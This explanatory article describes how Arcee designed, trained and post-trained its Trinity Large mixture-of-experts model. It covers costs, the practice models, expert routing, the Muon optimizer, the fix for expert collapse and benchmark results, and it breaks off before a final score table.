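At the largest labs, experiments and other development work can cost far more than the final training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. By its estimate, about $5 billion of that went to research and development, and only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, other research and unreleased models.

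At Arcee, the final run accounted for between 40 and 67 percent of the computing costs in the budget table. The share is high partly because Arcee could use other labs' findings and couldn't afford many experiments of its own. It also lost only about ten days to failed attempts at the large run. A founder working from Arcee's example should therefore budget at least three times the price of the final run, and more if the team hasn't already trained a smaller model or takes longer to get a run working.

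## Design decisions made before the run

Arcee had to choose most of Trinity Large's design before it could test that design at full size. A mistake might show up only after days on a cluster that cost about $200,000 a day, and the company could pay for only one full run. It also had to guess what would count as a good model six months later. The team targeted GLM-4.5's base model because, as Atkins told Interconnects, the newer 4.6 and 4.7 versions added post-training to it.

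### Three practice models

Arcee trained three smaller models before the large one, and each tested a different part of the plan. Skipping them would have saved several million dollars in computing.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Experts chosen per token | Training tokens | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-4.5B | 4.5 billion (all) | None, all parameters used | About 8 trillion | Adam |
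| Trinity Nano | 6 billion (1 billion) | 8 of 128 | 10 trillion | Muon |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion (3 billion) | 8 of 128 | 10 trillion | Muon |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 4 of 256 | 17 trillion | Muon |

AFM-4.5B tested whether Arcee could run a data pipeline and a training job from start to finish. Arcee managed both but learned that it needed to improve on math and code, so the next dataset had much more of each. Atkins also concluded that "we definitely need to juice our mid-training quite a bit," meaning that the last part of pre-training should contain more of the material the finished model will need. He had noticed that the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models seemed to do a lot of this in roughly the last 30 percent of training, and that their models were much easier to post-train than older ones.

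Mini was the main test of the mixture-of-experts design. Nano used the same recipe in an unusually deep and narrow shape, with 56 layers to Mini's 32, so the team could test whether depth helps a small model.

Arcee also used Nano as a cheap way to learn how to train a model on long documents. The team used a task that hides several labeled facts in a long text and asks the model for one of them. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Nano scored 0.38 out of 1 on texts of 128,000 tokens after training at that length, and 0.548 after training at twice the length. Better data and settings then raised the score to 0.864. Arcee had the resources to train Mini only at 128,000 tokens, but Mini still scored 0.888, which suggested that larger models learn the skill more easily.

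Arcee also learned from post-training Nano and Mini. It had moved both models to its old set of 64 H100s for this stage, where they proved hard to work with. For Trinity Large, it added fine-tuning to the pre-training software and kept the model on the pre-training cluster.

The practice models were less sparse than Trinity Large, which made them a poor test in that respect. Mini uses about 12 percent of its parameters for each token and Trinity Large about 3 percent, and Arcee had never trained a model that sparse. Atkins recalled that the logs from early attempts at the large run looked very similar to those from Nano and Mini until some of the experts collapsed. A small model that activated 4 of 256 experts per token would have been a closer test, though it might not have failed in the same way.

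### Four experts out of 256

Trinity Large has 60 layers, and a token passes through them in order. The first six are ordinary layers that use all their parameters. Each of the other 54 has its own set of 256 experts and a router, a small part of the model that selects which experts process the token.

By the time a token reaches a router, the model represents it as a list of 3,072 numbers that reflect both the token and its context. The router has a list of the same length for each expert. It multiplies the token's list by the expert's list, entry by entry, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

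score of expert i = σ(token · expert i)

Here σ is the squeezing function, called a sigmoid. The router then adds a small correction to each score and picks the four experts with the highest corrected scores. The correction is higher for experts that have recently received too few tokens. The router weights the four experts' outputs by their original scores, without the corrections, rescaled to add up to 1. If the four original scores were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

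Another expert, the shared expert, processes every token, bypassing the router. The layer adds the shared expert's output to the weighted outputs of the other four experts and to the token's original list. It then passes the result to the next layer, where a different router selects experts again.

Published summaries disagree about whether the shared expert is one of the four experts chosen for each token. Sirovatka and colleagues list one shared expert in addition to four of the 256, so five experts process each token. The layer sizes support this. Each expert has three grids of 3,072 by 3,072 parameters, or 28.3 million parameters, so five experts in each of 54 layers have 7.6 billion. Attention, the six ordinary layers and the vocabulary tables add about 5.7 billion, bringing the total to 13.3 billion. If the shared expert were one of the four, the total would be 11.8 billion, too low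 for the 13 billion that Arcee reports.

The same arithmetic gives 398 to 399 billion parameters in total, and Atkins gives 398 billion on the model card. For each token, Trinity uses only 1.56 percent of its routed experts but 3.3 percent of its parameters, because more than half of the parameters it uses are the same for every token.

By either measure, Trinity is much sparser than its target. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report by Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Tsinghua University, states that the target model has 355 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Atkins remembered, and that 32 billion of them, or 9 percent, are active. It also states that the model was trained on 23 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took more than three times as much computation as training Trinity Large. Sirovatka and colleagues nevertheless found that Trinity's base model scored competitively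 with GLM-4.5's.

Whether Trinity is sparser than Llama 4 Maverick depends on whether one counts experts or parameters. According to Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*, Maverick uses 0.78 percent of its experts for each token, half of Trinity's share, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.13 percent. But Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters, or more than 4 percent, which is a larger share than Trinity uses.

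Arcee also made Trinity Large's experts larger than those in its smaller models. Mini activates eight experts per token, and Trinity Large activates four, each with about four and a half times as many parameters as one of Mini's. Smaller experts give the router more possible combinations, but Arcee needed the speed of fewer, larger ones.

The risk of this design is that each expert trains on fewer tokens. If the router spreads tokens evenly, an expert in Trinity Large trains on about 266 billion tokens over the whole run, compared with 625 billion in Mini. An uneven router makes this worse, because an expert that gets few tokens learns little, and the router then becomes less likely to choose it. Arcee corrects the router's scores to prevent this, and had to redesign the corrections after the early attempts failed.

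### Local and global attention

Arcee wanted Trinity to handle long texts because an agent may need to refer to a whole software project or hours of its own work. In a standard model, every layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so reading a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Some recent Chinese models replace these comparisons with approximations that take less computation. Arcee chose a simpler method, in which most layers compare each token with only a limited stretch of the text just before it.

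Trinity Large has 45 local layers, in which each token attends to only the latest 4,096 tokens. It also has 15 global layers, one after every three local ones, which cover the entire text.

With 60 global layers, the model would make about 31 million comparisons for the last token of a text of 524,288 tokens (usually written as 512K), or roughly 400,000 English words. With Arcee's pattern it makes about 8 million, nearly all of them in the global layers. The pattern can't reduce comparisons by more than three-quarters, because a quarter of the layers still compare each token against the whole text. It doesn't reduce them for texts shorter than 4,096 tokens.

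Memory use falls by a similar amount. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, a model stores some numbers for every earlier token in every layer. Given the layer sizes in the technical report and 16 bits per number, a 512K-token text would need about 129 gigabytes if all the layers were global, more than an H100 can hold. Arcee's pattern needs about 33 gigabytes. Trinity also lets groups of six attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens, share their stored numbers. Without this sharing, both figures would be six times as high.

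A model trained on short texts often does badly on much longer ones, partly because of how it tracks word order. Most models, including Trinity in its local layers, rotate each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that comparing two tokens also shows how far apart they are. In a long text, some tokens are further apart than any pair the model saw in training, which produces unfamiliar angles. Trinity's local layers avoid this problem because they never compare tokens more than 4,096 positions apart. The global layers avoid it because they use no position signal.

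Arcee took this combination from published research. It carried some risk, since a layer with no position signal might find the right word in the wrong place. Later work has been encouraging. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) studied models that mix attention with and without position signals, and found that attention without them spreads more widely and is better at finding roughly where distant information is. Adding random noise to this attention also reduced performance on long texts less than adding the same noise to the other kinds. This suggests that the models rely on their other layers for precision.

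Arcee pre-trained Trinity Large on passages of 8,192 tokens, then trained it on about 117 billion tokens of longer material, including books, scanned documents and entire code repositories, in passages of up to 256K tokens. It changed only the global layers' range and left the local layers at 4,096 tokens, because the model recovered its accuracy much faster that way in early tests.

Sirovatka and colleagues report that the model scored 0.994 on the hidden-fact task at 256K tokens and 0.976 at 512K, a length it had never trained on. The score fell to 0.42 at a million tokens. Arcee had used the same task to choose its training settings, and finding a planted fact is much easier than following an argument through a long document. The 512K result shows that the model can still find facts at that length, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reasons over long documents.

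### The Muon optimizer

After a model processes a batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to improve the predictions. The optimizer is the rule for how far to move each one. Until 2025, nearly all large language models used Adam or its close variant AdamW, and Arcee had trained AFM-4.5B with Adam. For the Trinity models, the company switched to Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues had proposed in 2024.

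Adam treats each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so that all parameters move by roughly similar amounts. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a grid, or matrix, and adjusts the grid as a whole. In simplified form, each update has two steps:

M = β × previous M + gradient

new weights = old weights − η × orthogonalized M

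M is a running total of recent gradients, β sets how quickly old gradients fade, and η sets the size of the step. Orthogonalizing M keeps the directions in which it would change the layer but gives them all equal strength.

A layer with four parameters shows how Adam and Muon differ. Suppose the running total has the rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). It combines a change of strength 5, which affects both inputs in the same way, with a change of strength 1, which affects them in opposite ways. If the gradients have been steady, Adam scales all four numbers to about 1, so both rows become (1, 1) and the weaker change disappears. Muon gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which both changes have strength 1. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) explains that the purpose is to make the model learn in rare directions as well as the dominant few.

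Computing this exactly for every matrix in a large model would take too long, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton–Schulz. It applies the same short formula several times, each time pushing every strength closer to 1. Muon works only on matrices in the middle of the network, so Arcee kept AdamW for the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

Arcee expected Muon to help the model learn more from the same amount of text and to work well with large batches. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Muon needs only half as much computation as AdamW. Arcee needed large batches to keep all 2,048 processors busy, but beyond a certain batch size, some of the extra text is wasted. *MuonAll* (2025) describes tests by the company Essential AI in which Muon stayed efficient at very large batch sizes. Arcee started with about 100 million tokens per update and went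 up to 134 million after 4.9 trillion tokens, so the whole run took only about 139,000 updates.

A smaller benefit of Muon was that it uses less memory than Adam, because it stores one running total for each parameter instead of two. In the Interconnects interview, Atkins said Muon used a bit more memory, and Varun Singh, who led pre-training, corrected him.

The evidence for Muon was thin when Arcee chose it. Moonshot had just released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it had trained with Muon. Atkins said this showed that the method could produce a good model "if implemented correctly." But nobody had trained a second Kimi with Adam for comparison, so it was unclear how much Muon had contributed to Kimi's success. Lambert replied that his institute, AI2, would have wanted serious evidence and its own tests first. The reason for such caution, according to *Navigating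 LLM Valley* (2026), is that an optimizer that helps small models may lose its advantage on models with billions of parameters.

Arcee accepted the risk of using Muon because it lacked the time and money for a proper comparison with AdamW. Repeating even a tenth of the large run with AdamW would have taken more than three days on the full cluster. Nano and Mini had both trained successfully with Muon, which reduced the risk, but neither had an AdamW version for comparison.

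No widely available version of Muon could run across thousands of processors, so Arcee adapted one from Microsoft's Dion project. *Dion3* (2026) points out that the optimizer takes up a larger share of the computation when a model is sparse. The optimizer has to process all 400 billion parameters at each update, while the rest of the training uses only 13 billion per token. Large batches helped here too, because they meant fewer updates. By a rough count that assumes five rounds of Newton–Schulz and no duplicated work across processors, the extra arithmetic was less than 1 percent of the total. Arcee also processed each expert's matrices separately, so it didn't have to collect them from different processors first.

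Earlier users of Muon had found that some numbers inside attention could grow dangerously large. Arcee therefore rescaled the numbers that attention compares, a technique that had already worked in GLM-4.5.

Other developers have since chosen Muon too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Muon and its variants were clearly more common than AdamW among the most capable models with disclosed optimizers. This makes Arcee's decision look sound, though how much Muon saved on Trinity Large remains unknown.

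### Two methods Arcee did without

Atkins told Interconnects that Arcee decided against 8-bit training and multi-token prediction because it was already "throwing so many new things into the run at once." If something went wrong, each added technique would be another possible cause to rule out.

In multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek-V3 used, a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens instead of just the next one. The extra predictions give the model more to learn from, and can later speed up its answers by letting it draft a few tokens ahead. Arcee could leave out multi-token prediction without affecting the rest of the design.

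Atkins's account is too simple in the case of 8-bit training, which Arcee started with and gave up only after the early failures. Arcee chose it for speed, but 8 bits can represent only 256 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, and the rounding errors can add up over a long run. Nebius' *Prime Intellect*, a cloud company's account of its work with Arcee's computing partner, describes a 16-bit format as Prime Intellect's "trusted standard" for training large models, with 8-bit suitable only in some cases. Arcee changed five other things when it dropped 8-bit training, so nobody knows whether the 8-bit arithmetic caused any of the trouble.

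### Buying the data

Arcee hired DatologyAI, which had already prepared the data for AFM-4.5B, to prepare the training data so that its own staff could concentrate on training. Arcee's thirteen model builders were experienced in post-training but had never assembled trillions of tokens of text. They could have built their own data pipeline or downloaded a free dataset. Lambert thought a free dataset would probably be somewhat worse, and said his own institute's open models were short of tokens.

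Sirovatka and colleagues break down the synthetic part of the 20-trillion-token dataset by type, and DatologyAI gives the amount of ordinary web text.

| Part of the dataset | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Curated web text | 12 trillion |
| Synthetic web text | 6.5 trillion |
| Synthetic text in languages other than English | 1 trillion |
| Synthetic code | 0.8 trillion |

If Arcee sampled the synthetic text at the same rate as the rest, the 17 trillion tokens it used included about 7 trillion synthetic ones, not the full 8 trillion that Arcee and DatologyAI usually mention.

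DatologyAI made its synthetic data mostly by having models rewrite good web pages, for instance as questions and answers or in the style of a textbook. This differs from synthetic data that trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. Atkins told VentureBeat that the aim was to fit the same information into fewer tokens. For example, an encyclopedia article on volcanoes might become a set of short questions and answers about how they form.

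DatologyAI developed the method in response to what it calls a data wall, the point where adding more ordinary web text brings smaller and smaller gains. It admits that good synthetic text is hard to produce. A rewriting model can introduce mistakes, and nobody can check more than a tiny sample of trillions of tokens.

Arcee fed the data to the model in three stages. The full dataset had 13 trillion tokens for the first stage, 4 trillion for the second and 3 trillion for the third, with more math, science and code in the later stages. This followed the lesson from AFM-4.5B about the last part of training.

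Text in languages other than English made up only a small share of the training data. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) argues that under 8 percent is enough if the quality is high. The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Improving only the English half raised scores in the other languages by an average of 3.9 percent, and careful selection for each language raised them by 16.9 percent. However, DatologyAI sells the data, and the models it tested were less than a hundredth of Trinity's size. The paper also describes the whole dataset as coming from public sources. That gives Arcee part of an answer for customers who ask about the data's origin, but public text can still be under copyright.

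Because of the tight schedule, Arcee had to finalize Trinity's vocabulary before the multilingual data was ready, so it suits English and French better than Korean or Chinese. The same Korean text takes about 17 percent more tokens in Trinity than in DeepSeek's R1, which makes it slower and more expensive to process. Arcee also tested a vocabulary in which one token could cover several words. It needed 29 percent fewer tokens for English, but the small test models did no better on their tasks, so Arcee kept the standard kind.

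### Renting the cluster

Arcee rented the cluster from Prime Intellect, a research lab that also rents out computing power and could offer the machines and people who knew how to run them. According to Nebius, Prime Intellect pools processors from many cloud companies so that small teams can get more than any single provider would offer.

The main alternative was a cluster of Nvidia's previous-generation Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200. These were easier to get, and their software worked well. But Atkins told VentureBeat that the run would have taken two to three months on them instead of 33 days, and that by then "we're in a completely new generation of models." Arcee accepted immature software and more frequent breakdowns in exchange for finishing sooner.

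Before pre-training began on the B300s, Prime Intellect ran early experiments on 16 processors from Blackwell, the family that includes the B300, according to Nebius. Sixteen processors were enough to test whether the software ran, but far too few to reveal the problems of a cluster 128 times as large.

The two companies split each copy of the model across 128 processors. They trained 16 copies at once on different text, and at every update they combined what the copies had learned. Each server held eight processors and divided a layer's 256 experts among them, 32 to each. A token could then reach all four of its experts without using the slower network between servers.

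Prime Intellect stayed involved after the training ended. In *Leveraging NVIDIA to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (March 2026), the company mentions running Trinity for users of OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software to models from many developers.

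## Keeping the training run stable

Arcee could afford to restart Trinity Large early in the run but not late. At $4 per GPU-hour, abandoning the run after one trillion tokens wasted about $380,000, and abandoning it after ten trillion would have wasted $3.8 million. A second full run would have cost $6.5 million, which by McQuade's percentages was roughly two-thirds of Arcee's remaining cash. Every lost day also left less time for post-training on the same machines.

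In Arcee's early attempts, the software kept running but the model stopped improving. This kind of failure is harder to notice than a broken server, which stops training, so a run can keep costing money for days before anyone is sure it has failed.

### How the experts collapsed

Trinity Large's routers choose four of 256 experts for each token, so an even split would send each expert one token in 64. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced a measure of how far the busiest expert is above its fair share, called MaxVio (maximal violation):

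MaxVio = (tokens sent to the busiest expert − average per expert) ÷ average per expert

A MaxVio of 0 means tokens are split evenly among the experts, and 1 means the busiest expert has twice an even share. In Trinity Large, it could reach 63 if a single expert processed every token.

Sirovatka and colleagues report that the first few attempts began normally. The loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token, fell, and the router spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts. Then some experts began to receive more and more of the tokens while others dropped out of use, a failure called expert collapse. MaxVio stayed steady for a while and then climbed suddenly. The loss stopped falling, and test scores stopped improving. An expert that gets no tokens takes up memory but adds nothing to the model, so Arcee was paying to train a 400-billion-parameter model that used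 only some of its parameters.

Arcee first tried milder remedies. It lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and changed two settings in the normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the model in a steady range. Each change helped for a while, but then the experts collapsed again. With little time left, the team made six changes at once. The best known is a new method for balancing the experts.

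### The fixed-step rule

The early attempts adjusted the routers' corrections to the experts' scores, known as biases, with the rule that Wang and colleagues had developed at DeepSeek, and that Arcee had already used for Nano and Mini. After each batch of text, the rule changes every expert's bias by the same amount:

new bias = old bias + γ × sign(average load − expert's load)

The load is the number of tokens the expert received, and γ is the fixed step. The sign is +1 for an expert with too few tokens and −1 for one with too many.

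The bias can't settle. Suppose an expert would get exactly its share of tokens with a bias of 0.0304, and γ is 0.001. When the bias reaches 0.030, the expert gets slightly too few tokens, so the rule raises the bias to 0.031. The expert then gets slightly too many, so the rule lowers the bias back to 0.030. The bias keeps moving between these two values, and some tokens keep switching experts as it does.

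A smaller step would reduce the wobble but slow the response to serious imbalances, because an expert 1 percent over its share gets the same correction as one with ten times its share. Wang and colleagues ran into both problems on a model with a billion parameters. A step of 0.0001 left the loads uneven early in training and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later, so they settled on 0.001.

Arcee suspected that this wobble had set off the collapse, and that more experts made it worse. The combined size of the steps in a layer grows with the square root of the number of experts, so it is 41 percent larger with Trinity Large's 256 experts than with Mini's 128. The technical report presents this explanation as a hypothesis, based on the assumption that each expert has a fixed ideal bias, but The Decoder presented it in April as the root cause of the failure.

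### Arcee's replacement, SMEBU

Arcee's new method is called Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates, or SMEBU. It makes small corrections for small errors and larger ones for larger errors, up to a limit. For each expert, it does the following after every batch:

1. v = (n̄ − n) ÷ n̄
2. ṽ = tanh(κ × v)
3. Δ = λ × ṽ, minus the average of λ × ṽ over all the experts in the layer
4. m = β × previous m + (1 − β) × Δ
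5. new b = old b + m

Here n is the number of tokens the expert received, n̄ is the average per expert, and v is the expert's shortage as a fraction of that average, so v is negative for an expert with more tokens than average. The constant λ, which Arcee set to 0.0005, limits the size of the correction. Δ is the proposed change to the bias b, and m is a running average of these changes. Subtracting the average in the third step stops all the biases from drifting up or down together. Such a drift would not change which experts the router picks.

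The soft clamp is tanh, a function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Near zero it is almost a straight line, so the correction shrinks as an expert approaches its fair share and can reach zero. Further out the curve flattens, and κ controls how soon. With κ set to 2, an expert with twice its share gets 96 percent of the maximum correction, and one with ten times its share gets barely more. Arcee had also tried corrections that grew in proportion to the error without limit. These evened out the loads quickly at first but made training unstable later.

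The fourth step adds momentum. Arcee set β to 0.5, so half of each change comes from the latest batch and half from the previous value of m. This smooths out random differences between batches.

For example, suppose four experts share 400 tokens, an average of 100 each. The table shows how much each rule changes their biases, in millionths, with γ set to 0.0005 to match λ and no momentum from earlier batches.

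| Expert | Tokens | v | ṽ | Fixed-step change | SMEBU change before momentum (Δ) | SMEBU change applied (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | −0.80 | −0.922 | −500 | −461 | −230 |
| B | 102 | −0.02 | −0.040 | −500 | −20 | −10 |
| C | 98 | +0.02 | +0.040 | +500 | +20 | +10 |
| D | 20 | +0.80 | +0.922 | +500 | +461 | +230 |

The fixed-step rule changes the biases of experts A and B by the same amount, even though A is 80 percent over its share and B is only 2 percent over. SMEBU changes A's bias 23 times as much as B's.

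Suppose that in the next batch A gets 180 tokens again, while B gets 98. The fixed-step rule raises B's bias by 500, undoing its last change. SMEBU raises it by only 5, because the −5 carried over from the earlier change cancels half of the new +10. A's bias falls by another 346, more than the first time, because its imbalance has lasted.

### The other five changes

Arcee had only briefly tested SMEBU, at a very small scale, before using it on the large run. It made these changes at the same time:

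| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic in place of 8-bit | Smaller rounding errors |
| z-loss, a small penalty on very large output scores | To stop the scores for the next token from growing out of control |
| A balance penalty within each passage, with a weight of 0.0001 | To spread each passage's tokens over more experts |
| Six ordinary layers before the first experts, up from three | To give the routers steadier input |
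| Attention only within a single document | To remove noise from unrelated texts in the same passage |

Replacing three expert layers with ordinary ones also made the model smaller, by about 21 billion parameters based on the layer sizes in the technical report. That would explain why Arcee announced a model of 420 billion parameters in December and released one of about 400 billion. Arcee must also have restarted training from the beginning, since the new layers had different parameters.

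One of the six changes, z-loss, can't have stopped the collapse, because a bug left its weight at zero. Arcee turned it on partway through the successful run, when the largest output scores kept growing. Arcee found that its planned weight of 0.0001 destabilized the model and cut it to 0.000001, after which the scores stopped growing. Z-loss is the only one of the six with its own before-and-after comparison, though that comparison is for the growing scores rather than the collapse.

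After the changes, MaxVio stopped climbing, the experts stayed in balance and the loss kept falling. Sirovatka and colleagues measured these results but can't say which change was responsible. SMEBU might have been enough by itself, the balance penalty might have worked without SMEBU, or the 16-bit arithmetic and extra layers might have fixed a problem that began outside the routers.

To find out which of the five working changes were needed, Arcee could have removed each in turn and trained for another trillion tokens, to the point where the early attempts had failed. That would have taken about ten days on the full cluster and cost $1.9 million. Even then, if two of the changes were each enough to prevent the collapse, removing either one alone would have made no difference, and both would have looked unnecessary. Arcee continued the run instead, which was sensible with so little money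 left, but it doesn't know which of the changes its next model needs.

The summary of Atkins's talk in AI Council's *Technical Talks* lists the switch to SMEBU among "the decisions that actually mattered," but the technical report doesn't support such a confident claim.

### Later evidence on the fixed step

Several teams have since tested the fixed-step rule in controlled experiments, though not against SMEBU. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) compared it with a rule that scales the correction to the error. They trained small models first on books and then on code. After the switch, the two rules did about equally well with 16 experts, with MaxVio at 0.33 for the fixed step and 0.30 for the scaled one. With 64 experts, MaxVio was 0.80 for the fixed step and 0.40 for the scaled one, which fits Arcee's suspicion that fixed steps work less well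 as the number of experts grows. But no experts fell out of use under either rule, and the models predicted text almost equally well.

In *ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team tested much sparser models, which used three of 768 experts for each token. They report that MaxVio peaked at 211 with the fixed step and at 15 with their own method, which scales corrections to the error and adds an extra one when an imbalance is getting worse. The final loss was the same to four decimal places with both methods. With the fixed step, imbalance was worst early in training because large errors were corrected slowly, whereas Trinity's early attempts started out balanced and failed later.

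These results show that the fixed step balances experts less well, but they neither show nor rule out that it makes them collapse. Trinity's attempts broke down at around a trillion tokens, while the longest runs by Jin and colleagues ended at 560 billion. Stopping earlier may also be why both teams did well with unclamped corrections, which had failed late in Arcee's own tests.

Another possible cause is Muon, Trinity's optimizer. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained small models with Muon and with AdamW. Early in training, the busiest expert in the first expert layer received about four times its fair share of tokens with Muon and 1.1 times with AdamW. Halving Muon's learning rate reduced its figure to 1.7 times. If the same thing happened in Trinity Large, it could explain why lowering the learning rate helped for a while.

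Hernanz also describes early runs of another model, Laguna M.1, in which experts began to collapse at about 450 billion tokens. Those runs used Muon with a balance penalty, so experts can collapse even without the fixed-step rule. Like Arcee's run, they left out a rescaling of Muon's steps that Moonshot uses.

But Muon can't be the whole explanation either, because Nano and Mini combined it with the fixed-step rule and trained without trouble. Trinity Large differed in its size and in how few of its experts it used at a time. Atkins partly blamed this sparsity when he spoke to Interconnects. The sparsity may have turned a weakness in the balancing rule, the optimizer or both into a failure.

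Other developers share Arcee's doubts about fixed steps but have chosen different remedies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 calculates each bias directly from the scores in the previous batch. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the step constant at the start of training, then gradually shrinking it toward zero. DeepSeek-V4 still uses the biases together with a balance penalty, a combination Arcee adopted only after the collapse.

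### Spreading out long documents

Arcee also changed the order of the text before the third and last stage of pre-training. A 100,000-token book filled about twelve of Trinity Large's 8,192-token passages, and the usual software puts these one after another. A few long documents can then take up too much of a batch, so the model adjusts to their subjects and has to readjust in the next batch. Shuffling the documents beforehand doesn't solve this, because the pieces of each document stay together.

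Arcee's solution, the Random Sequential Document Buffer, keeps thousands of documents open at once and tracks its place in each. To fill a passage, it picks a document at random and continues from where it left off. If that document ends before the passage is full, it picks another. The next passage starts with a new random choice, so a book's pieces stay in order but are scattered among other texts. Each processor's buffer held up to 8,192 documents and refilled when it was down to 4,096.

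To measure the buffer's effect, Arcee divided each batch into small parts and compared the highest loss of any part with the average. In a small experiment, the buffer reduced this gap by 46 percent. Without the buffer, Arcee needed batches seven times as large to get the same reduction. The buffer also made extreme jumps in the size of the gradient much rarer.

In Trinity Large, the gap shrank by a factor of 4.23 after Arcee introduced the buffer, and the step-to-step variance of the loss fell by a factor of 2.4, making a typical jump in the loss about a third smaller. Sirovatka and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement may have come from the data, because the third stage also used a different mixture of text. The small experiment is better evidence that the buffer works, since the buffer was the only difference.

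The report suggests that uneven batches may be one reason large models become unstable, but this remains a hypothesis. The buffer can't explain why Trinity Large avoided another collapse, because the first 85 percent of the run went well without it.

### Hardware faults and the loss record

As Arcee had expected, the new B300s failed intermittently. Many of the faults produced XID errors, the codes Nvidia's software reports when something goes wrong with a GPU. Updates to the machines' built-in software, or firmware, gradually reduced the problem. In the meantime, Arcee moved the work to spare servers and restarted. It had shortened restarts by speeding up the software that loads the training text and by using fast shared storage.

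A monitor alerted the team if three minutes passed without a completed training step. Steps took about 20 seconds on average, so the run would normally have completed about nine in that time. At $4 per GPU-hour, three idle minutes cost about $400, while a stall that went unnoticed for eight hours overnight would have cost about $65,000. Sirovatka and colleagues don't give the number of faults or the total time lost.

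Despite the interruptions, Trinity Large trained on all 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that can set a model back or ruin it. The report's graph shows the loss at every step, without smoothing that could hide a spike. Atkins told Interconnects that the run was "very stable" after the bad start. It still needed attention, since the team turned on the z-loss, upgraded PyTorch and added the document buffer during the run.

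The record covers only the successful run, and the lack of spikes doesn't show that the experts were healthy, because the loss in the failed attempts leveled off instead of jumping. MaxVio stayed under control until the end, which is better evidence. Nano and Mini, which used the fixed-step rule, also finished without a spike.

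## Post-training and what the finished model could do

After pre-training, Arcee still had to teach Trinity Large to follow instructions and operate other software. It had little time left on the B300s, so it ran only what Sirovatka and colleagues call "a relatively light post-training phase." They describe the result, Trinity-Large-Preview, as a preliminary release.

### From base model to Preview

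Preview's post-training had two stages. The first was instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from example conversations, so it learns to produce similar replies. Arcee combined public examples with its own, which it built from human-written prompts and instructions generated by stronger models, then filtered for quality, formatting and length.

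Many of the coding examples were recordings of work in progress. Arcee ran multi-step coding tasks in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and saved the edits, the calls to other software and the test results. These recordings show the model what correct code looks like, as finished programs would, and also how to respond to a failed test by reading the error, changing the file and running the test again.

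Arcee trained on examples of up to 64,000 tokens and truncated longer ones. It kept the learning rate at or below a tenth of its pre-training peak, since small updates help preserve what a model has already learned.

The second stage was a short round of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task without an example reply to copy, a scorer grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Arcee checked answers automatically when a task had an objective test, such as whether the answer followed a required format. For other tasks it used a reward model, a second model trained to grade replies. Automatic checks are safer because the model being trained can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

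Reinforcement learning can leave expensive processors idle, since an attempt can't be graded until the model has written it. Arcee used Prime Intellect's prime-rl software, which has one group of processors write attempts while another adjusts the model's parameters, so neither has to wait for the other. The drawback is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model.

### Two more months for Thinking

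For Trinity-Large-Thinking, Arcee expanded both stages. It worked for two months on 1,152 H100s, which together had about a quarter of the B300 cluster's rated speed. According to Atkins's model card, the training material included recordings of tool use, multi-step agent tasks and long chains of reasoning. Arcee has published much less about this round than about Preview. The technical report came out in February, before the work was finished, and the model card doesn't give the number of tasks or the grading method.

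The model card gives an example of the kind of job Arcee had in mind. A customer asks to cancel a subscription and gives an email address. The model has to look up the customer with one program, find the customer number in the result and pass it to a second program that cancels the subscription. Each step depends on the one before, so one wrong number can ruin the attempt.

Three tests show how much post-training changed the same base model. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic subjects. AIME 2025 is a 30-problem math competition for American high-school students.

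| Test | Base model | Preview | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.9 | 63.3 | 76.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.0 | 75.3 | 83.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Not reported | 24.4 | 96.3 |

On AIME, Preview solved about 7 of the 30 problems and Thinking about 29. Some of that improvement comes from longer working rather than new skill. Preview answered directly, while Thinking could write pages of working first, which takes more computing every time someone uses the model.

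The reasoning also makes the model harder to set up. An agent program has to save the model's intermediate steps and send them back with each new request. The model card warns that if the program discards them, the model can lose track on complex jobs and produce faulty commands. For instance, it may write a command inside its reasoning, where the agent program won't carry it out.

### The release scores

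Arcee compared Thinking with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, and with three Chinese open-weight models. The table gives the scores from the model card in percent.

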